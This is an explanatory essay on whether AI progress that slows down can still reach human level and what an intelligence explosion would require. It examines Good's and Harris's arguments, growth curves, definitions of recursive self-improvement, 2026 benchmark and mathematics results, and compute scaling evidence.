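# Can slowing AI progress still reach human level, and what would an intelligence explosion need to assume?

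## What is the difference between reaching human level and an intelligence explosion?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that perform intellectual tasks. An AI system's capability is how well it performs such tasks on some stated measure. Human-level AI matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, which is a much higher bar than beating them at some, as a pocket calculator does at long division. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and capability grows at an accelerating rate until it is far above human level.

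Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that AI progress continues, at whatever speed (continuation); that continued progress reaches human level (arrival); and that, from then on, AI research done by AI makes progress accelerate (acceleration).

Progress can continue without AI ever reaching human level, if the yearly gains shrink so quickly that capability levels off below it. AI can also reach human level without progress speeding up. Suppose, on an invented scale, that people score 100 and the best AI system scores 60, and that researchers add five points a year. AI reaches human level in eight years, and AI systems then take over the research. They are better at it than people were, but the remaining problems are harder, and the two effects cancel out, so AI still gains five points a year. Sixteen years after the start, it scores 140, well above any human, and progress has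 not sped up. The argument that any rate of progress is enough, which the author Sam Harris popularised, is an argument that AI will reach human level, and it would hold in this example even though there is no intelligence explosion.

Some people in the field, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, expect something close to that world. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because friction offsets much of what AI adds to AI research. He still thinks AI could soon meet the everyday standard for "artificial general intelligence", which he describes as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. That is a looser standard than matching people at nearly everything, but it is coherent to expect very capable AI soon and no takeoff afterwards.

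Progress could also start accelerating before AI reaches human level, because an AI system might be excellent at AI research but mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying progress at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability raises future research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. That point is not tied to human level or any other particular level of intelligence.

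### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form. In an early version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will "clearly occur", and people will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many.

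*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the version of the argument that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

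Good's argument starts from a machine well above human level, and he supported the step up from human level with only a guess about cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his conditional claim about what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed.

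The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". His premises establish only that a machine can design a better machine. For an explosion, the better machine must design a better one still, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Even with repetition, there may be no explosion, because the gains can shrink. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1,000 points on some scale, its successors score 1,100, 1,150 and 1,175, and each later gain is again half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none ever reaches 1,200.

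The inference can also fail if each improvement takes longer than the last. If every machine is 10 percent better than its designer, but each design takes twice as long as the previous one (one year, then two, then four), ten rounds of improvement take 1,023 years and raise capability to about 2.6 times its starting level.

A defender of Good could reply that better designers should work faster and find larger improvements, the opposite of the trend in these examples. That may be right, and Good himself expected electronic components to run about a million times faster than those of the brain. But the problems may still get harder faster than the designer improves, and Good gave no reason to rule this out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a formal treatment by nine economists, concludes that the explosion may not follow if new ideas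 become harder to find, or if a bottleneck such as computing hardware limits progress however much everything else improves. After Good, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close the gap in the argument with an explicit premise linking gains in intelligence to gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### What counts as accelerating growth

Whether progress "accelerates" depends on how we measure growth. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the explosion idea, distinguishes relative from absolute growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Relative growth is the percentage change, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the amount added, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3. Five common curves behave differently on the two measures.

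| Curve | Amount added each year | Percentage growth rate | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Shrinks | Falls | Record-wet years at a weather station |
| Linear | Stays the same | Falls | A jar that gets the same coins every week |
| Exponential | Grows | Stays the same | Savings at a fixed rate of interest |
| Hyperbolic | Grows without limit before a fixed date | Rises | The speed a late driver needs to be on time |
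| Logistic | Grows, then shrinks towards nothing | Falls, slowly at first | The number of pupils who have heard a rumour |

The weather station shows how slow logarithmic growth is. If the climate does not change, the first year automatically sets a rainfall record, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a new one, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. On average, that gives about three record years in the first ten, five in the first hundred and seven or eight in the first thousand. But the count has no upper limit and will eventually pass any number.

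The average speed a driver stuck in traffic needs to catch a flight follows a hyperbola. If the airport is 60 kilometres away and the gate closes in an hour, the driver needs to average 60 kilometres an hour. If the traffic does not move, the required speed rises to 120 with 30 minutes left, 240 with 15 minutes left, and 3,600 with one minute left. It passes every finite speed before the gate closes, and mathematicians call the moment of closing a finite-time singularity. No car can reach unlimited speed, and a model that contains a singularity must stop describing the world at some earlier moment.

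Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to last while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that a spell of fast growth is poor evidence that it will last. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. He recalls a famous 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the population infinite by 2026, whereas the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion around 2100. The early part of a logistic curve, which eventually flattens, is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. For example, when ten pupils in a school of a thousand know a rumour, nearly everyone they tell is hearing it for the first time. Later, most of the pupils they tell already know it, so the rumour spreads more slowly.

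This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it does not show that progress would level off early. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI progress might follow a hyperbola for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability before reaching some limit, so what matters is how high that limit is.

Exponential growth fits neither camp neatly, because each year adds more than the last but the percentage rate is constant. It can also be very slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. He contrasts this with a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

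So exponential growth need not be explosive, but Thorstad's arithmetic depends on the growth rate as much as on the shape of the curve. A quantity that doubled every month would also grow exponentially, and most people would call its thousandfold increase in ten months an explosion. Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, can look slow for decades if it starts from a low enough rate. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known example. According to Thorstad, most people who write about an intelligence explosion have had something faster than exponential growth in mind.

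### The disputed meaning of recursive self-improvement

The process that would drive an intelligence explosion is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the broadest sense, this means AI helping to develop better AI, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s, and probably coined it, as an extension of Good's argument.

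Everyone who uses the term "intelligence explosion" has in mind some feedback from models' capability to their further improvement, but they disagree about how much feedback is needed. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Whitfill and Cunningham identify three recent uses of the term. Some people apply it to any such feedback, some only to fully autonomous improvement, and others only to feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth.

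*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a much stricter definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). For them, RSI is an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they write that "we are not there yet". Lambert's definition is strict in a different way. The loop must run without outside help, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not wear the process down. On this definition, RSI necessarily leads to an explosion, so anyone who doubts the explosion has to deny that RSI is happening, however much of the research AI has taken over.

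An older dispute concerns what counts as "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky originally meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, which is different from a company full of automated researchers. The post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* similarly distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which an AI turns itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals. The difference could matter for speed, because a program that edits itself might in principle finish a round of improvement quickly, while a laboratory that builds a successor has to wait for experiments and a training run.

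These differences can make news reports seem to contradict each other. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, a process it called recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark wrote for Anthropic that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. Both statements can be true, because Axios used the broad sense and Favaro and Clark used the narrow one. Clark has used both senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes him separating a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound.

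The broad sense of RSI is useful because it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion follows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses this sense, defining RSI as AI facilitating its own research and development. It treats an explosive transition as a possible result, particularly if systems improve themselves with full autonomy. Even full autonomy would not guarantee an explosion. In the invented example of the scale from 60 to 140, machines did all the research after the eighth year and progress stayed linear.

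Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Growth meets this standard if its percentage rate rises as the technology improves, even when outside inputs such as staff and chips are held fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, which is much narrower than the ordinary meaning. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition, but it still excludes much of what looks like takeoff from outside, such as a laboratory whose models improve faster only because it has bought three times as many chips.

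## Can progress that keeps slowing down still reach human level?

The argument that any rate of progress is enough reached most people through Harris's (2016) TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has more than six million views on TED's own site. Harris asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind one, people permanently stop improving intelligent machines. He said intelligence is so valuable that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this. Behind the other, the machines improve every year until they are smarter than we are.

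Anyone who doubts that conclusion, according to Harris, has to find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Computers already beat people at some narrow tasks, and the brain, which consists of nothing but atoms, can think flexibly about many different subjects.
2. People will keep improving their machines. They want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, and to understand economies and the climate, and all of that takes intelligence.
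3. Humans are not near the peak of intelligence. If we put a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on one line, the line very probably runs a long way past von Neumann.

Harris deliberately left the speed of progress off the list. "Any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", he said, so the argument needs neither exponential growth nor Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. It therefore avoids a common objection to AI forecasts, that some impressive trend is about to end. Even *It's not Intelligence*, a hostile reply on Conscious Entities, a blog about the mind, grants that this is a more sensible version of the usual case.

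If intelligence is physical information processing, human-level AI is possible. If people keep working on it, AI keeps improving. If humans are far from the peak of intelligence, AI need not stop at our level. But these three assumptions don't determine how much the yearly improvements add up to. The assumption about the peak comes closest to doing so, but it concerns the whole range of possible minds, and a particular line of engineering could stop improving long before the end of that range.

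### When do shrinking gains add up to enough?

Suppose an AI system gains half a point in the first year, a quarter of a point in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on forever. The system improves every year, but each gain is half the size of the last. After n years the total gain is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the system always falls short of one point by the size of its latest gain. If human level is more than a point above the start, the system never reaches it. Mathematicians call a sum like this convergent because it approaches a fixed number.

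Now suppose that the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They also shrink towards zero, but their sum diverges, meaning that it has no upper limit. We can see this by grouping the terms after 1/2 so that each group is twice as long as the one before. The first group, 1/3 and 1/4, adds up to more than 1/2. So do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight terms from 1/9 to 1/16, and every later group. The groups never run out, so the total eventually passes any number we choose.

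The total grows very slowly, though. It passes 2 after four terms and 5 after 83, but takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one term a year, reaching 10 would take longer than the time since the last ice age ended.

The two kinds of progress can also look very similar while they are happening. If we raise each denominator in the divergent sum to the power of 1.1, the tenth gain falls from 0.100 to 0.079. Few real measurements of technical progress could detect such a small change, but the new sum converges and never exceeds 10.6.

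Harris's argument must also assume that the gains still to come add up to more than the distance left to human level. His point about incentives gives this some support. Researchers can switch methods before the old one stops improving, and intelligence is worth so much that someone will pay to search for new ones. Progress could therefore continue even if each method levels off. But the gains from successive methods can shrink too. Methods that each add ten points would eventually pass any level, but if each adds half as much as the one before, the total stays below a fixed limit, which could be short of human level. The incentives make it likely that people will keep looking for new methods, but they may not find large enough gains.

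### One present, four futures

An invented example shows when the shape of progress matters, and how much. Suppose a capability score is 50 in the twenty-fifth year of a research programme and is rising by one point a year. People score 100. The table gives four curves that fit these facts, where t is the number of years since the programme began.

| Path of progress | Formula | Score 1 year from now | Score 10 years from now | Score 50 years from now | Years until 100 |
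|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 + t | 51.00 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Square-root | 10√t | 50.99 | 59.2 | 86.6 | 75 |
| Logarithmic | 50 + 25 ln(t/25) | 50.98 | 58.4 | 77.5 | About 160 |
| Levelling off at 90 | 90 − 40e^(−(t−25)/40) | 50.99 | 58.8 | 78.5 | Never |

The square-root curve, 10√t, reaches 100 when t is 100, which is 75 years from now. The logarithmic curve reaches 100 when ln(t/25) equals 2, in about year 185 of the programme, because each doubling of the programme's age adds only 17 points. The last curve closes a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to 90 each year, so it never reaches 100.

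Nobody could tell these curves apart today, because they have the same current score and the same current rate of improvement. Next year they will differ by two hundredths of a point. Past records would help only a little, since all four scores were between 37 and 40 ten years ago, and a test with an error of two or three points would hide the difference. Waiting can even mislead, because the curve that levels off at 90, and so never reaches human level, stays ahead of the logarithmic curve for about the next 66 years.

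The outcome depends just as much on how high human level is. If people scored 60 instead of 100, all four curves would reach human level within about 12 years, so the choice of curve would hardly matter. If people scored 80, the linear curve would take 30 years and the logarithmic one 58, and even the curve that levels off would get there in 55. "Any progress is enough" is therefore a good rule only when AI is already close to human level.

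Harris also thought that the date didn't matter. When AI researchers said that superhuman AI was 50 or 100 years off, he called this a non sequitur, since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. His answer is reasonable if the wait is 50 years, and perhaps if it is 160. It is much weaker if the wait is 12,000 years, and it does not apply if AI never reaches that level.

### Does the human brain settle the question?

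The natural reply to arguments about ceilings is that human-level intelligence already exists in the brain, which runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Harris made this argument when he said that we know matter can produce general intelligence "because our brains have managed it".

This is a very strong proof of possibility. It rules out any law of physics that would keep every material system below human level, and it shows that reaching that level does not take a planet's worth of energy or material. Someone who accepts it can still say that the brain does something no computer can do, but they then have to explain what that is and why it should affect performance. Human-level AI is defined only by whether a machine does the tasks as well as people do, not by whether it is conscious or works in the same way.

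The brain shows that at least one arrangement of matter performs at human level, but it is much less useful for predicting when AI will reach that level or whether a given method will get there. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air can fly, but an inventor in 1500 could not have learned from them that the first powered aeroplane would fly in 1903, or that copying their flapping wings was the wrong approach. A method of building AI could level off at 90 for reasons unrelated to physics, such as running out of data to learn from.

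A stronger version of the reply is that, if every other approach failed, engineers could try to copy the workings of a brain in a computer, cell by cell. If intelligence is information processing, a faithful enough copy of a human brain would perform at human level, so at least one method could get there. This argument counters the claim that human-level AI might never arrive by any route. It doesn't show when it might arrive, since nobody has made such a copy of a human brain, or whether today's language models will reach human level.

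### Is intelligence one scale?

So far the example has treated capability as one number, as does Harris's line from the chicken to von Neumann. Conscious Entities objects that this is where the argument goes wrong, because "intelligence" lumps together three different things: computation, inventiveness and agency. Machines are plainly getting better at computation, meaning the manipulation of numbers by rules, but this progress need not carry over to the other two.

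The Conscious Entities post argues that inventiveness may not be a single capacity, because ideas depend on what has come before. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in antiquity, but he could not have taken it further without the metallurgy for strong boilers. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after studying tropical species and reading Malthus. Perhaps humans already have about as much originality as the state of knowledge allows them to use, in which case a more inventive machine would gain little. The post also holds that a machine cannot overtake us at agency, the capacity to have desires and plans, because something either is an agent or isn't.

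The post reported few signs of original thought in AI, but the mathematical results of 2026 are hard to describe as anything else. Its claim that agency is all or nothing is also doubtful, at least for practical agency, because people differ a great deal in how well they make plans and carry them out, and machines can too.

A stronger objection is that intelligence has no single scale, but this weakens Harris's argument less than it seems to. If human-level AI means matching people across nearly all intellectual tasks, we can measure each ability on its own scale and ask when AI reaches human level on each. Harris's conclusion then becomes a claim about many abilities, and he has to assume separately for each one that the gains add up to enough to reach human level.

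This makes human level harder to reach, because the date depends on the slowest abilities. Suppose there are twenty abilities, each now at 50 and rising by a point a year, with people at 100. Nineteen keep rising at that rate, and one levels off at 90. In 50 years, AI matches people on 95 percent of the abilities, but it never matches them on all of them. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on how we read the word "nearly", which no measurement can settle.

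Harris made another argument in the talk that doesn't rely on scales. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the brain's chemistry, he said, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Conscious Entities answers that computers have become vastly faster over the past twenty years and we still wait for them to finish, so we cannot assume that thought speeds up at the same rate as the hardware. Neither side mentions that the argument starts with a machine already as clever as the researchers. It may help explain what happens after AI reaches human level, but it gives no reason to think that AI will get there.

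### Where AI stands against people in late 2026

AI has already passed human level in some abilities, so we don't need to extrapolate for those. But the clearest test of how well it handles unfamiliar situations is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, and there it is still far behind. The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game to learn how it works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The foundation set the difficulty by trying the games on people, who can solve all of them. When it launched the test in March 2026, it reported that the leading AI models scored under 1 percent.

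Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a special one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person in the tests on 96 percent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100 percent, but only with the special set-up, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

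The two set-ups differ in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one step to the next, and the software compresses long histories to fit the model's context window. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained.

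People who play these games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a set-up that prevents the model from doing this seems to handicap it. But people don't need a specially adapted set-up to remember things, so the higher score may not be a fair comparison either. The 100 percent score is the better guide to what AI can do at its best, but the 70 percent is a useful warning that a model can do much better or much worse than people depending on a setting that most users never see.

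AI has improved even faster at mathematics. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. By mid-2025 they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with one case where it fails, so most of the results needed a general argument.

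Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

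The Riemann hypothesis was one case among many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. OpenAI's October release alone would put the number in the hundreds. djbinder considers the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems and sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

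These results bear on one possible reason for a ceiling below human level, which is that language models learn first from text that people wrote. In mathematics, the models have not leveled off at about the standard of those people, and no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to imitate.

### What AI still does worse

The same results also show that AI is still much worse than good human mathematicians at explaining an argument to colleagues, which is an ordinary part of a mathematician's job. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn his proof into something a mathematician could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Melissa Lee of Monash University, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mathstodon, described a similar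 complaint about the October results. A senior colleague of hers found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but said the paper would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

People also still guided some of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search by starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The partnership was impressive, but it does not show how far either would have got alone.

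OpenAI's model also failed to settle the great majority of the problems it tried. The 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, and full solutions cover roughly 6 percent of those 4,000. No human mathematician could match that in the same time, or even read 4,000 open problems properly.

The evidence is thinner outside mathematics and games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called success on the ARC tests impressive but no proof of artificial general intelligence. Writing on the day ARC Prize published the September scores, he predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers are easy to verify. The strongest results fit that prediction, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof and a puzzle game ends when the player has solved it. Running a hospital department or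 negotiating a treaty has no such check, and progress there could follow a different and slower curve.

### Is "human level" still one threshold?

The results of 2026 make it hard to place AI on Harris's line from the chicken to von Neumann. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but was scoring badly on puzzle games that people can solve. The model would have to be placed both beyond von Neumann and behind the ordinary person.

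The answer also depends on which humans we compare AI with. ARC Prize compares models with the median person who tried its games. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reserves "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a higher bar than either, because mathematicians collectively had failed to do it for 167 years. A system could pass the median person at a task decades before it passes the best person, or only a few months before if progress is quick.

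ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than matching people's results, since a machine that needs a thousand times as much practice would fail. GPT-6 Astra met the efficiency requirement on the games, at least as measured by the number of actions. But the definition is very demanding because it covers every skill a human can learn, so an AI that learns even one badly would not meet it.

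The idea of human level is still useful. If AI one day matches good professionals at nearly everything, people will notice without a precise definition. Until then, it is more accurate to think of many thresholds that AI passes at different times, including some it has already passed. For those abilities, we no longer need to ask whether slowing progress can reach human level. Where AI is close, almost any curve will get there, as in the example where people scored 60. The doubt about convergent gains matters only for abilities where AI is still far behind or where nobody has a good way to measure the distance.

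Only a few of these thresholds matter for an intelligence explosion, since it depends on AI's ability to do AI research. That research requires writing code, designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth the computing time, and a weakness in any one of these could slow down the rest.

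## Is machine intelligence growing sub-linearly, or does that depend on the measure?

Computers have improved exponentially for decades in processing speed, memory and how far ahead they can search. If machine intelligence rose in proportion, it would grow exponentially for as long as those trends continued. Thorstad argues that, on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing capacity has instead brought at best linear growth in performance. He calls this sub-linear growth, meaning sub-linear relative to computing power, so performance can fit his description without slowing down over time.

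His main evidence comes from five fields that rely on heavy computation. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared records of the computing power used in each field with the quality of the results. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with roughly the same gain in quality.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains | Data points |
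|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

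From 1957 to 2019, chess programs used 38 percent more computing power each year and gained about 38 points a year in Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against one another. The gap between growth in computing power and improvement in results is wider in weather forecasting. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, while the error of its three-day forecasts fell only from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

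The evidence is uneven. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded five usable data points. The oil result uses only BP's data, because the data for three other companies were too thin or too erratic, and it includes a correction for the easy wells running out. Software also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to credit the gains to computing power. Thompson and colleagues mention that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more power. If anything, this helps Thorstad's case, because extra computing power alone added fewer than 242 points if better software supplied some of them.

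A bigger problem is that three of the five measures have a built-in limit. A forecast error cannot fall below zero, and neither a folding score nor a success rate can pass 100. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase, a folding program that scores 80 would reach the maximum after three more tenfold increases. Scores like these could not grow exponentially for long however good the programs became, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about how fast machine intelligence is growing.

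Thorstad also argues from hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He says anyone who accepts the figure must explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much, and show that it does what the explosion argument needs, such as making machines proportionally better at designing other machines.

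### Slower than computers, or slower every year?

Chess performance improved far more slowly than computing power, but its improvement did not slow down. If capability is the logarithm of computing power, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, say ten points. If computing power keeps growing tenfold every two years, capability rises by five points a year indefinitely. This growth is linear, and by the argument about continued progress it would eventually reach any human level.

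The steady gains depend on computing power growing exponentially. Suppose it instead grows as the cube of time. Between years 10 and 20 it increases eightfold, which adds nine points. The next eightfold increase takes until year 40, and the one after that until year 80. Capability grows logarithmically with time in this case, so each further nine points takes twice as long as the last.

This is why Thompson and colleagues worry about the end of Moore's law. Much of the growth in computing power has come from chips getting cheaper. If that stopped, the next 242 points of chess rating would cost ten times as much as the last 242.

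Thorstad goes further, writing that if intelligence grows sub-linearly in computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in capacity. That is true of a logarithmic relation but not of every sub-linear one. If capability is the square root of computing power, for example, a hundredfold increase in power gives only a tenfold increase in capability. But if computing power doubles every year, capability still grows by 41 percent every year, which is exponential.

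| Computing power over time | Capability, if it is the logarithm of computing power | Capability, if it is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | Stops growing | Stops growing |
| Grows as the cube of time | Adds less each year | Adds more each year |
| Doubles every year | Adds the same each year | Grows 41% a year |
| Grows hyperbolically | Goes to infinity on the same date | Goes to infinity on the same date |

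The data from the five fields do not settle which relation is right. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same records, in which performance rises as computing power raised to a small exponent, between 0.02 and 0.11. These explained somewhat less of the variation than the logarithm did for chess, somewhat more for Go and about the same for protein folding. With an exponent of 0.05 and computing power that doubles every year, performance would grow exponentially, but by only 3.5 percent a year.

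### What the scaling laws measured

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to experiments, that describes how a model's loss falls as its developers use more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every word a person will write. The rest is called the reducible loss.

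The best-known scaling laws date from 2020, and an exponent of about 0.05 for computation is typical of that period. With that exponent, the reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). To halve the loss, developers need 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. That would take ten years even if they used four times as much every year.

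Thorstad takes these laws as further support because they show less than the proportional returns that an explosion argument like Chalmers's requires. The laws show steeply diminishing returns to computation when the method stays the same, but developers also change the method. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms alone reduced the computation needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At the old exponent, using 700 times as much computation would cut the reducible loss by 28 percent.

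It is also unclear how much a 28 percent cut in the loss matters. The loss is an average over all the text, and most words are easy to predict. A small improvement in the average could come from slightly better guesses at common words, or from getting the decisive step of a proof right. If computation grows fourfold a year, three descriptions fit the same model: the loss falls by a smaller amount each year, it falls by 7 percent each year, and its inverse grows exponentially.

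### One chess record on three scales

Chess shows the problem most clearly, because Elo ratings have an exact meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so each 100 points multiplies the odds by 10^(1/4), or about 1.78.

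Suppose that a program starts level with an opponent who never changes, and gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Rating | Odds of winning | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Over the same eight years, the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the share of the points levels off, so a journalist could report steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau.

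We can convert the real chess record in the same way. A gain of 37.6 points a year multiplies the odds by 1.24, so playing strength grew by about 24 percent a year and doubled roughly every three years. Between 1957 and 2019 it rose by a factor of about 670,000. A tenfold increase in computing power added 242 points, which is a fourfold increase in strength. Strength therefore grew sub-linearly relative to computing power, as Thorstad says, but exponentially over time.

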